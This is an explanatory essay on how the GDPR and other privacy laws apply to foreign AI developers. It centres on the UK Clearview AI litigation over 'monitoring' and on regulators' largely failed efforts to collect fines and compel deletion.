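# Data protection law as a way to reach foreign AI developers

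## Why do data protection authorities have any say over AI developers?

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. The main statute in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Every EU member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces the regulation, and many countries outside the EU have similar laws and regulators. These authorities have a say over AI developers because developers collect and use information about people on a very large scale, though data protection law gives the authorities no general mandate over AI. The people live all over the world, while most of the large developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Regulators have used privacy law against the American companies Clearview AI (facial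 recognition), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Meta (Facebook), and against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### Personal data, processing, controller and legal basis

If a rowing club in Poland posts a photograph of the winner of its spring regatta on its public website, with her full name in the caption, both the photograph and the name are personal data under EU law, even though anyone can open the page. The term covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's national authorities, uses names, pictures and contact details as its standard examples of directly identifying data in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it adopted in July for public consultation. Some US states, including California and Oregon, exempt "publicly available" information. Hong, Hutson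 and colleagues observed in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that a company could therefore argue that much of what it scrapes from the web falls outside Oregon's law.

Processing is almost anything an organisation does with personal data, from collecting and storing to disclosing and deleting. The club processes the photograph when it posts it. An AI developer processes it when its crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, saves a copy for training. The controller is whoever decides why and how the processing happens, and has most of the duties under the GDPR. The club is the controller for its website, and the developer is the controller for its copy. According to the EDPB, a developer that tells a contractor what to scrape will generally still be the controller, and a developer that takes over a ready-made dataset is responsible for how it uses that data.

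A controller also needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. The rower did not consent to AI training when her club posted the picture. Posting it herself would not have counted as consent either, because the EDPB does not treat publication on an open page as consent to scraping. A developer also cannot infer consent from the absence of a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers should leave alone on a website. Private developers cannot realistically ask millions of strangers for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent on three conditions. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant. It must need the personal data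 for that purpose, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative. Finally, the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

The weighing is the most difficult part, and much depends on what people could reasonably expect. People can expect a developer to take a picture they upload to an open platform that warns its users about scraping, but not one they upload to a platform that blocks crawlers and rules out AI training. The rower's case is harder because the club published her picture and she may not know it is there. Safeguards also matter. The EDPB would not let a company rely on legitimate interest if it gathers public voice recordings for a voice generator and does nothing to limit misuse. It would generally let a text developer do so if the developer keeps to material people have plainly made public, names its sources and takes steps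 to stop the model from reproducing its training data. Whether training on personal data is lawful in Europe therefore depends on engineering choices, which an authority has to examine before it can decide.

Stricter rules apply to special category data, which includes data on health, beliefs, sexuality and biometric identity. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or manifestly made the data public. Developers that scrape at scale collect such data even if they don't intend to. Hong and colleagues found that one training dataset contained a picture of a couple, with a caption that named a high school student at a queer event. The picture came from a news article for which the student had given an interview, but agreeing to an interview does not mean agreeing to have the picture used to train an image model.

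These rules remain in force for now but may change. The European Commission has proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the member governments' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and streamline AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament has not settled its position. Talks there have paused after a split within the largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a December article from the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

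### Where developers handle personal data

A developer handles personal data when it scrapes the web for training material, when people talk to its product, when its model produces statements about real people, and when an AI agent works inside somebody's accounts.

The rower's photograph is the sort of item that ends up in a training set. Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022. They ran detection tools over the pictures and text in a random 0.1% of it, checked flagged items by hand, and found passports, credit cards and birth certificates. They estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 résumés and at least 100 million faces that the makers' blurring tool missed. It is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool, because companies often keep their training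 data secret. But CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an older dataset that the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney used.

Conversations with chatbots are a more intimate source. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats. The training data could include uploaded files and health information. The study relied on policies that often left out essential details, and outside researchers could not check the systems themselves, but an authority with a legal right of access can.

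A model's answers can contain personal data too. If somebody asks a chatbot about the rower and it falsely replies that she once served a doping ban, the company has processed inaccurate data about her, even if she has never used the product. Accuracy is one of the basic principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, and the EDPB extends it to a model's output wherever the developer can expect that output to include personal data.

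AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, also process personal data in the accounts and files that users connect to them. An agent that sorts a user's email reads messages from dozens of people who have not agreed to this. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, says that data protection issues that used to centre on training now continue into deployment. Agents also make it less obvious who the controller is. The Spanish regulator holds that controllers stay responsible for what the agent does, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary, *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*. An outside service that processes personal data to make the agent work will typically be a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the UK regulator, the ICO, reminds organisations that build agents, as well as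 those that deploy them, of their legal obligations. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists four authorities that published on the subject between November 2025 and March 2026. The authorities' reports and guidance indicate how regulators read the law, but they do not bind courts.

### What an authority can do under the GDPR

Each national authority in the EU has all the powers that the GDPR gives to data protection authorities. The table shows how the main ones apply to a developer that copied the rower's photograph.

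| Provision | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Article 58(1) | Demand any information the authority needs for its tasks, conduct audits, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment | Find out which websites the developer scraped and what it kept |
| Article 58(2)(d) | Order the company to bring its processing into line with the law, in a specified way and by a deadline | Require a public notice and a working way to object |
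| Article 58(2)(f) | Restrict or ban processing, for a time or for good | Forbid further use of the dataset |
| Article 58(2)(g) | Order correction or erasure | Have the photograph and caption deleted |
| Article 66 | In exceptional and urgent cases, adopt provisional measures on the authority's own territory for up to three months, without first going through the usual procedure with other authorities | Stop the processing of data about people in Poland while the investigation continues |
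| Article 83 | Fine up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; for lesser breaches, €10 million or 2% | Penalise training without a legal basis |

An order under Article 58(2)(f), or limitation order, is the most forceful of these short of a large fine. Italy's authority, the Garante, announced one against OpenAI on 31 March 2023, with immediate effect. According to DataGuidance's *Italy* (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. These objections concern three of the four points at which a developer handles personal data, and the Garante raised them under a statute six years older than ChatGPT.

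For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the higher ceiling on fines is 4 per cent of turnover rather than €20 million, which comes to billions for the largest technology firms. This ceiling covers breaches of the basic principles, processing without a legal basis, and refusal to obey an authority's order or give it access. A company that ignores a limitation order therefore commits a further offence, but it may ignore the resulting fine too, so the fine has force only if the authority can collect it.

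Authorities also get results without formal orders. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of many large technology firms because their European headquarters are in Ireland, and it reviews AI products with companies before launch. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work as voluntary for the companies and separate from the regulator's formal inquiries.

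Regulators in other countries have fewer or different powers. The UK keeps its own version of Article 58 in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, while the United States has no general federal privacy law. Even so, by the time King and colleagues wrote in 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete personal data they had used to train AI systems, along with the algorithms, though none of the three was a large developer of language models.

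### Three questions about jurisdiction

A regulator's action against a foreign company raises three separate questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

- Does the law, on its own terms, apply to the company?
- Will a court uphold that claim if the company contests it?
- Can anyone make the company obey?

The law's territorial scope determines whether it applies. Article 3 of the GDPR covers companies with an establishment in the EU and, broadly, companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A legislature can write such a rule to cover the whole world.

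Under Article 78, a company that challenges an authority's decision must do so in the courts of the authority's own member state. European judges would therefore normally be the first to consider whether European law has overreached. A court in California or Beijing could still view the same decision differently.

Compliance depends on a state's power to enforce its orders, and the GDPR offers much less here. Article 55 gives each authority its powers on the territory of its own member state. Article 50 tells the Commission and the authorities to develop cooperation with countries outside the EU, but it doesn't give them a means of collecting a fine there. The EU itself restricts foreign orders. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or agency requiring a company to hand over personal data can generally be recognised in the EU only under an international agreement. There is little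 reason to assume that other states will be more generous with European orders.

A law can apply to a foreign developer without changing what the developer does. If the developer that copied the rower's photograph has no office, staff or bank account in Europe, a Polish court may confirm that the GDPR applies to it, and the company may still carry on as before. A company can also give way before any court has ruled. DataGuidance reported that, within a week of the Italian order, OpenAI told the Garante it believed it was complying with the law but offered changes anyway. The regulator in that case had leverage, the ability to change what a foreign developer does, whether through legal compulsion, cost or access to a market.

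### Two senses of safety

People who talk about AI safety may be thinking of either of two dangers. The first is harm to users and other individuals, such as a false story about the rower, a fake nude image made from her photograph, or a leak of medical details that somebody typed into a chatbot. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation of AI systems and models themselves, partly addresses such harm. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The second danger is severe risk, such as a model that gives expert help with building a weapon, or one that its developer can no longer control. Safety oversight, meaning public supervision to prevent serious harm from AI, has to deal with both.

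Data protection powers fit harm to individuals far more easily than wider risks to the public. Article 58(1) of the GDPR lets an authority demand any information it needs for its tasks, and the tasks listed in Article 57 concern the protection of personal data. An authority investigating the rower's complaint can ask to see the training set. It is much less clear that it could ask the same developer for tests of whether the model can help design a pathogen, since those tests may not involve anyone's personal data.

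## When does the law reach a company with no office in the country?

The GDPR can apply to a company with no office in the EU if the company offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. A developer that opens its chatbot to European users will usually meet the offering test. The monitoring test matters most for developers that collect data about people in Europe but offer them nothing. UK judges have examined the monitoring test in detail in the litigation over Clearview AI, which scrapes photographs of faces from the web and charges police forces to search them.

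### The tests in Article 3

Article 3 applies to particular processing activities, so a company can fall under the GDPR for one activity and outside it for another. The EDPB explains this in its Guidelines 3/2018 on territorial scope. The main UK ruling on the subject, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), quotes the guidelines at length and relies on them. Under Article 3, people must be in the EU when the company makes its offer or monitors them, whatever their nationality or residence, so the GDPR can protect an American tourist from an app that tracks her around Kraków.

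A company with an office in the EU falls under Article 3(1), which covers processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" there, wherever the computers are. A branch or subsidiary is the usual example of an establishment, but the legal form is not decisive. The company needs some real activity in the EU through stable arrangements, and the EDPB accepts that a single employee can be enough. A website is not an establishment just because people in the EU can open it.

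Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR covers companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not those people pay, so a free chatbot counts. Under recital 23, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, it must be apparent that the company envisages serving people in the EU. Signs of this include prices in euros, ordering in a local language and references to European customers. It is not enough that people in the EU can access the company's website.

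Offering a service to some people may bring other people's data under the law. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a man living in the UK sued a Californian news site and its journalists over articles about him. The site offered its journalism to readers in Europe, but he was the subject of the articles rather than a customer. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales thought it arguable that Article 3(2)(a) covered his data, because the processing was related to the offer. The court only had to decide whether his claim had a real prospect of success, and nobody had argued for a narrower reading. If later courts adopt the same view, a developer that launches a chatbot in Poland could bring its training data about people in Poland under the GDPR, including data about the Polish rower, even if she has never used the chatbot.

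Article 3(2)(b) covers processing related to monitoring people's behaviour, provided the behaviour takes place in the EU. The GDPR does not define monitoring, but Recital 24 refers to tracking people on the internet, including possible later use of the data for profiling, which means evaluating people automatically, for example to predict their preferences or behaviour. The EDPB's examples include behavioural advertising, tracking through cookies, CCTV, and market studies based on individual profiles. The EDPB does not consider all online collection or analysis of data about people in the EU to be monitoring, because it thinks the word implies that the company has a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data about their behaviour. A developer that collects text and pictures to build a general-purpose model can argue that it has no such purpose.

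The UK GDPR contains the same tests, with the United Kingdom in place of the EU.

### Clearview's first win

Clearview is a Delaware company and had no UK presence in May 2022, when the ICO fined it £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Its programs copy photographs from public web pages, discard those without a face, and convert each face into a list of numbers called a vector. Similar faces get similar vectors, so a client can upload a picture of somebody and receive up to 120 similar faces, with links to the pages where Clearview found them. By October 2022 the company held more than 20 billion images and was adding about 75 million a day.

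UK clients had run 721 searches during a trial in 2019 and 2020. By the time of the fine, however, Clearview's clients were in the United States and other countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico. The ICO therefore argued its case on monitoring. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions, and the tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. It reasoned in four steps:

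1. Behaviour is what people do, as opposed to what they look like or are called. A description of it will contain a verb. Where somebody is, whom they associate with, what they carry and which sport they play all count.
2. Clearview's clients monitor behaviour, because they use search results to find out what people have done and to decide what to do about them. A single search can be enough, although identifying a person is not monitoring in itself.
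3. Clearview does not monitor anybody, since turning faces into vectors and grouping them is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about behaviour. But its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, which could not happen without the database. Clearview was therefore within the law's territorial scope.
4. The processing nevertheless falls outside the law's material scope, meaning the kinds of activity that the law covers. All the clients carry out law enforcement or national security work for foreign states, and EU law does not govern the activities of foreign governments.

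The last step in the tribunal's reasoning decided the case, and it was the weakest. The tribunal had explained why a foreign police force might be beyond the reach of the GDPR, but not why a private company that supplies the police would be.

### How the Upper Tribunal reversed the result

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO on 6 October 2025. They first considered material scope, meaning which activities the law covers. Article 2(2)(a) excludes any "activity which falls outside the scope of Union law", and the parties disagreed about what those words cover. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case in support of the ICO, argued that they cover only matters that EU member states had kept for themselves, such as national security. The ICO argued that they cover everything beyond the EU's powers, including what foreign states do. Clearview argued that they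 also cover companies whose work is closely connected with that of a foreign state.

The Upper Tribunal chose Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had already held that the exclusion must be read narrowly. Clearview's barrister had compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges remarked that it would be strange for the club's rules to deal with people who had never joined.

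Clearview further argued that when a police officer uploads a photograph, its processing and the officer's become "two sides of the same coin", so regulating Clearview means indirectly regulating a foreign police force. The judges answered that the client and the company carry out separate tasks, one after the other, like the parties to any transaction that involves an exchange of data. Clearview also does much of its processing, including all the scraping and sorting, before a client uploads anything.

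The Upper Tribunal went further than the First-tier Tribunal and held that Clearview itself monitors people. It adopted an example from the ICO's barrister, in which a hotel leaves a camera running in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that somebody could watch it if necessary. The judges defined monitoring to include the automated collection, sorting, classification and storage of data with a view to possible profiling later, by the same company or another one. Under this definition, a company can be monitoring people even if no human looks at the data and the company does not sort it by behaviour.

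The evidence about one man in the database illustrates the judges' reasoning. Clearview had collected police mugshots of him, pictures of him with the same child over a period of time, and pictures of him smoking, drinking, performing music and carrying a handgun. It had arranged all of these so they were ready to search, whether or not a client ever uploaded his picture. The judges thought the First-tier Tribunal was wrong to consider only the vectors and the indexing, and not the rest of what Clearview collected and why.

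This definition is broad, and its main limit is the company's purpose. Without the words "with a view to", almost any large collection of web pages would qualify. The judges acknowledged that merely gathering data about behaviour was unlikely to be enough, given the Court of Appeal's comments in *Soriano* and the EDPB's guidelines. They stressed that Clearview also analyses the data and files it by person, for clients who investigate people.

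The Upper Tribunal also agreed with the First-tier Tribunal that a company can fall under Article 3(2)(b) because of another party's monitoring. Clearview cited European Commission documents from 2012 and 2016 that described the law as applying to companies that monitor people and didn't mention companies that assist them. The judges found these summaries too brief to settle the point. They preferred the EDPB's guidelines, in which an American cloud provider falls under the GDPR because it stores data for a health app that monitors users in the EU. The comparison is imperfect because the cloud provider acts on the app company's instructions, while Clearview acts independently. But the ordinary meaning of "related to" supported the ICO's position, and Clearview's barrister conceded that her client would be in "grave difficulty" if the case were decided on ordinary language alone.

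Clearview also argued that it could not know what its clients did with their results. The judges replied that it knew in general how they used the service, because it marketed the service as an investigative tool. They also declined to require "the strongest possible connection" between a company's processing and the monitoring.

The ICO also did not have to identify a particular person in the UK whom a client had monitored. The First-tier Tribunal had found it inevitable that such a large database contained people in the UK, and more likely than not that clients monitored some of them. The Upper Tribunal let those inferences stand. It held that the ICO had jurisdiction and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

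### The objection from comity

Clearview relied throughout the case on comity, the respect that states owe each other's authority. Its argument had two parts, one about private companies abroad and the other about foreign governments.

British courts presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate people in other countries unless it says so, partly out of respect for other states and partly because such rules are often futile. In a 2021 case about the American engineering company KBR, the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its statutory powers to compel a foreign company with no UK presence to hand over documents held abroad. The statute contained no words extending the power to such companies. Clearview argued from such cases that even where a law does apply abroad, a court should choose the reading that extends it the least. It added that the GDPR is an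 especially heavy regime, with large fines and orders that could close a business.

The Upper Tribunal accepted the presumption but held that it did not help Clearview. Article 3(2) expressly covers companies outside the EU, and the recitals explain why. The judges said that once a legislature has made that choice, courts should interpret its words in the usual way. They also distinguished the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Google v CNIL* (2019), which Clearview cited to show that data protection rights stop at the EU's borders. That ruling held that when Google granted a request under EU law to remove links from its search results, it did not have to remove them worldwide. The ruling concerned the extent of one duty, and the same court had said that the EU had the power to impose a worldwide duty.

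The judges make a strong case that the GDPR can apply abroad, but their answer is less conclusive on how far it applies, because Article 3(2) does not define "monitoring" or "related to", which Clearview wanted the court to read narrowly. A higher court could agree that the law applies abroad and still read either phrase more strictly. Clearview also complained that applying the whole GDPR to a company because of a little incidental processing of data about people in the UK would be disproportionate. The Upper Tribunal treated this as a matter for the later hearing on the fine and the enforcement notice, with no bearing on jurisdiction.

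The other part of the objection concerned foreign governments. Everyone in the case agreed that the ICO cannot regulate a foreign state's own policing. Under the UK's State Immunity Act 1978, a private company can share a state's immunity, but only for acts in the exercise of sovereign authority. The courts have also protected agents of foreign states. In a 2007 case about Mongolian gold, for example, a Canadian bank had immunity because it acted as agent for Mongolia's central bank.

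Clearview had stressed its independence from its clients to show that its processing was unrelated to their monitoring. This made it harder to claim a share in their immunity. Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent, and claiming to be its clients' agent would have strengthened the link between its processing and their monitoring. The Upper Tribunal found no authority that gives immunity to an independent company selling a commercial service to a state.

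### The Court of Appeal hearing

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had published no judgment by early December. The appeal concerns the territorial scope of both the EU and the UK GDPR, according to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR* (2026), written for the chambers whose barristers represent both sides.

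The appeal has three grounds. Rijo (2026) describes them in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the ICO, so the account comes from one side.

- Ground 1 is that Clearview does not itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK.
- Ground 2 is that its processing is not "related to" monitoring by its clients in the sense that Article 3(2)(b) requires.
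- Ground 3 is that, even if the processing is related to the clients' monitoring, it falls outside the UK GDPR because it forms part of a service to foreign states.

If the court rejects ground 1 and finds that Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal fails, because Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities. If Clearview wins on grounds 1 and 2, no monitoring remains to bring it under the law. Ground 3 decides the appeal only if Clearview wins on ground 1 and loses on ground 2.

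Ground 1 therefore also matters most for other technology companies. At the hearing, Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A judgment would bind tribunals in the UK but not the courts of EU member states, even where UK and EU law use the same words.

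### Canada and Australia ask different questions

Canadian law has no equivalent of the monitoring test. Courts instead weigh several links together to decide whether the activity that the law regulates has a "real and substantial connection" to the jurisdiction. They consider comity as part of this test, because a weak connection is a reason not to apply the law to somebody abroad.

Four Canadian privacy commissioners investigated Clearview jointly and reported in 2021. They found a connection to Canada because Clearview had collected images of people there, had promoted its service to Canadian police, and had the Royal Canadian Mounted Police as a paying customer. Clearview objected that it had since left the Canadian market. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the provincial commissioner's jurisdiction in December 2024, and the province's Court of Appeal ruled on the dispute on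 18 February 2026 (2026 BCCA 67).

The commissioners could point to marketing and customers as well as data collection. A court would have much less to weigh if a developer had only scraped the web. But the Canadian test does not require a regulator to show monitoring, so the dispute over that term in the UK tribunals need not arise.

Australia's Privacy Act applies to a foreign company that carries on business in Australia. In May 2023 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that Clearview did so by repeatedly copying images from servers in Australia, because gathering images was part of its business. Clearview did not need an office or current customers there. The Act also used to require that the company had collected or held the information in Australia, but Parliament removed that condition in December 2022.

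The European and Australian tests can therefore lead to opposite results for the same photograph. Whether Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies depends on where the person is, while the Australian ruling depended on where the computer was. Many Australians put their photographs on platforms that store them in other countries, and an Australian server may hold photographs of people who have never visited Australia.

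### A developer with no office and no customers

Suppose a company in Seoul crawls the public web and copies billions of pages, including the one with the rower's photograph and name. The company filters the collection, trains a general-purpose model on it, and publishes the model on its own website for anyone to download. It has no office, staff or customers in any of the countries below and does not advertise there. The table shows how each test would probably apply if the company had copied an equivalent photograph from the country concerned.

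| Test | Facts that matter | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Material scope, Article 2 GDPR | A private company processes personal data by computer for its own purposes | Met |
| Establishment, Article 3(1) | The company has no stable arrangement in the EU | Not met |
| Offering goods or services, Article 3(2)(a) | A free download can be an offer, but access from Poland does not show an intention to serve people there | Probably not met |
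| Monitoring by the developer, Article 3(2)(b) | The company stores a record of what the rower did, with no plan to profile her | Unsettled, probably not met |
| Monitoring by somebody else, Article 3(2)(b) | People who download the model may use it to profile others | Unsettled |
| Real and substantial connection, Canada | Collecting data about people in Canada is the only link | Unsettled |
| Carrying on business, Australia | The crawler repeatedly copies pages from servers in Australia | Probably met |

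The UK GDPR would lead to the same results as the EU GDPR. Whether Australian law applies depends on how the company obtained its data. If it downloaded a ready-made dataset from a server in Virginia and never crawled servers in Australia, the reasoning of the 2023 ruling would be harder to apply.

The offering test is harder to apply when other companies use the model. Suppose a start-up in Warsaw downloads it and builds a homework assistant for Polish schools. The start-up is offering a service in the EU, but it is unclear whether the training in Seoul is "related to" that offer. Clearview argued that Article 3(2)(a) applies only to the company that makes the offer, and that Article 3(2)(b) must be read the same way. The Upper Tribunal replied that "related to" can describe different relationships in the two provisions. It did not have to decide whether one company's training could be related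 to another company's offer.

Whether the developer itself monitors the rower depends mainly on its purpose. The photograph records her behaviour in Poland, since it shows her rowing there. A regulator could add that the company collected, filtered and stored the page automatically, and that the Upper Tribunal does not require a human observer or sorting by behaviour. The company also knows that some users will ask the model about named people. If the model can reproduce what its training data contained about the rower, it could serve as a rough index of her public life.

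The company would answer that it collected the page to teach a model about language and images, and keeps no file on the rower. Clearview's database was organised by person and existed only to let clients look people up. The EDPB expects a monitoring company to have a specific purpose for reusing data about behaviour. On the reasoning in the Clearview ruling, the company has the better argument. It would lose that advantage if it built a tool to identify strangers or compile dossiers on them, because it would then be collecting data to profile people.

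The hardest issue is whether scraping for training is "related to" monitoring by the model's users. An employer might use the model to assess job applicants, or an investigator might use it to sort through someone's social media posts. The developer's work made this monitoring possible, and under the Upper Tribunal's reading it does not matter that a separate company does it. A regulator might not have to prove a particular instance of monitoring. If millions of people had downloaded the model, a tribunal might infer that some of them were using it to monitor people in Europe, much as the First-tier Tribunal drew inferences from the size of Clearview's database.

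The link is weaker than in Clearview's case for two reasons. First, Clearview promoted its service for investigations, while a general-purpose model has many uses, most of which involve no monitoring. Second, the person being monitored may not be someone whose data was used to train the model. Article 3(2)(b) refers to monitoring "their behaviour", meaning the behaviour of the people whose data the company processes, and the Upper Tribunal looked for a relationship between the processing of a person's data and the monitoring. The employer who assesses an applicant will normally supply the applicant's CV, and the rower's photograph contributed, at most, a little to the general ability of the model that assesses it.

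A regulator could respond that every answer from a model depends on the training data as a whole, just as every Clearview search compares the new face with the whole database, including people who never appear in the results. But a Clearview search uses each person's vector directly, and it is much less obvious that a model uses the rower's data when it summarises somebody else's CV.

The UK rulings do not settle the matter, because neither tribunal had to consider a general-purpose model. Lawyers still expect the case to affect AI developers. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the First-tier Tribunal's decision important for how AI companies may use personal data in training. If the Court of Appeal rejects ground 1, the ICO will keep a definition of monitoring that it could try to apply to developers directly. If Clearview wins on ground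 1 and loses on ground 2, the ICO would instead have to look at what users do with a developer's model and how closely the training is connected to that use. A win for Clearview on ground 3 would do little for the company in Seoul unless that company also worked for foreign governments.

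## What happened after regulators ordered Clearview AI to stop?

Clearview had paid none of its EU fines by April 2025, and it has kept collecting photographs. It left the Canadian, UK and Australian markets, but largely before any regulator there had issued a binding order. Nine sets of authorities acted against the company between 2021 and 2024 on much the same facts, so their experience is a good guide to what an order can achieve against a foreign company that doesn't want to obey it.

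Clearview's product, a search engine for faces scraped from the web, hardly changed after the orders. Each result still links to the page where Clearview found the picture. The Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) that those pages can reveal a person's name, relationships, politics and religion.

Clearview's database grew quickly. It held over 20 billion images in October 2022, and an Australian tribunal recorded 30 billion in 2023. In September 2024 the company's website advertised more than 50 billion, according to *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024), an AFP report published by Fortune. The latest figure is 60 billion, from the headline of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on the case.

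### The orders and Clearview's answers

| Authority | Date | Order | Clearview's answer | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | Delete the face vector of one man who had complained | Said it had deleted certain data | No fine |
| Canada (federal, British Columbia, Alberta, Québec) | Joint report February 2021; provincial orders December 2021 | Stop offering the service, stop collecting, delete | Had already left the market; called the rest impossible; challenged the provincial orders in court | No fine |
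| Australia | 14 October 2021 | Stop collecting images from people in Australia; delete those it held | Appealed, then withdrew in August 2023 | No fine |
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million; stop and delete | Did not reply to the notice | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800; stop and delete | Appealed; Court of Appeal judgment pending | No reported payment; appeal pending |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million; stop and delete | Did not respond at any stage | Nothing |
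| France | October 2022 and May 2023 | €20 million; stop and delete; then €5.2 million for non-compliance | Ignored a formal notice in 2021 and missed its hearing | Nothing |
| Austria | May 2023 | Delete data | No deletion reported | No fine |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million; stop, or pay up to €5.1 million more | Filed no objection; denied publicly that the GDPR applied | Nothing |

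The entries for EU fines are as of April 2025. France fined Clearview first for the original breach and then for failing to comply with the order to stop and delete. AFP incorrectly reported that the second penalty was for not paying the first. A year after that second penalty, the Dutch authority also set a penalty for continued non-compliance, a conditional €5.1 million.

Clearview hired lawyers and fought regulators in the UK, Canada and Australia, where it faced a fairly small fine or none. In the EU, where its fines came to nearly €96 million before the conditional Dutch penalty, it mostly did not respond. The Dutch authority said that Clearview could not appeal its fine because it had not objected to the decision, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*, a law firm's news report. Losing the right to appeal would matter little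 to Clearview if it did not expect to pay.

### Fines that nobody could deliver or collect

Clearview had not paid "a single euro" of roughly €100 million in European fines, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia.

The Greek authority could not deliver its decision to Clearview. The GDPR requires most companies outside the EU that are subject to it to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact, but Clearview never did. The authority therefore sent the notice through the Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. In September 2024, more than two years after the fine, the consulate recorded that it could not serve the notice because no representative of the company had come to receive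 it.

Italy also sent its notice through its New York consulate and got no reply. In 2024 the Italian authority asked the state's lawyers for advice, and they recommended hiring a US law firm. In France, Clearview was unresponsive at an earlier stage, when it ignored a formal notice and then did not attend the hearing on its fine.

Greece's tax authority would normally have collected the money. A spokesperson for the data protection authority told Solomon that it could not begin the process, because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. The spokesperson added that the other authorities that had fined the company faced the same problem and that they were discussing it together.

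The Greek officials had expected this. Two sources at the authority said that it had considered a reprimand but chose €20 million, the maximum, to signal how seriously it took the breaches. One official called this a strategy of "name and shame" and said, "We don't expect to get the payment." Announcing the fine therefore achieved part of what the officials wanted, because it made news and showed other companies how the authority read the law. But a company that sells to American police forces has less to fear from bad publicity in Greece than one that needs Greek customers.

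The evidence of non-payment is strongest for Greece, where the authority confirmed it in writing. The Dutch authority refused interviews and would not release its correspondence with Clearview. The evidence about deletion is less direct, because no outside body has reported inspecting the database. Solomon wrote only that Clearview appeared not to have deleted European data. One of Solomon's reporters in the EU used their right under the GDPR to ask whether Clearview held data about them, and received no answer. Clearview's own statements are better evidence, because it has repeatedly said that it cannot pick out the people the orders cover, which is hard to reconcile with having deleted their data.

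### What Clearview gave up

The clearest change was in where Clearview sold its service. The four Canadian commissioners began their joint investigation in early 2020, after the press reported that Clearview was marketing to Canadian clients. Clearview stopped marketing to them by July 2020, seven months before the commissioners published their findings. This chronology comes from the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's decision in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026).

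Police in the UK and Australia had only tried out the product, in 2019 and 2020. By October 2023 Clearview had announced that it would no longer serve police in the UK or the EU, according to a lawyer at Pinsent Masons. Solomon found that people in the EU could apparently reach the search tool only through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

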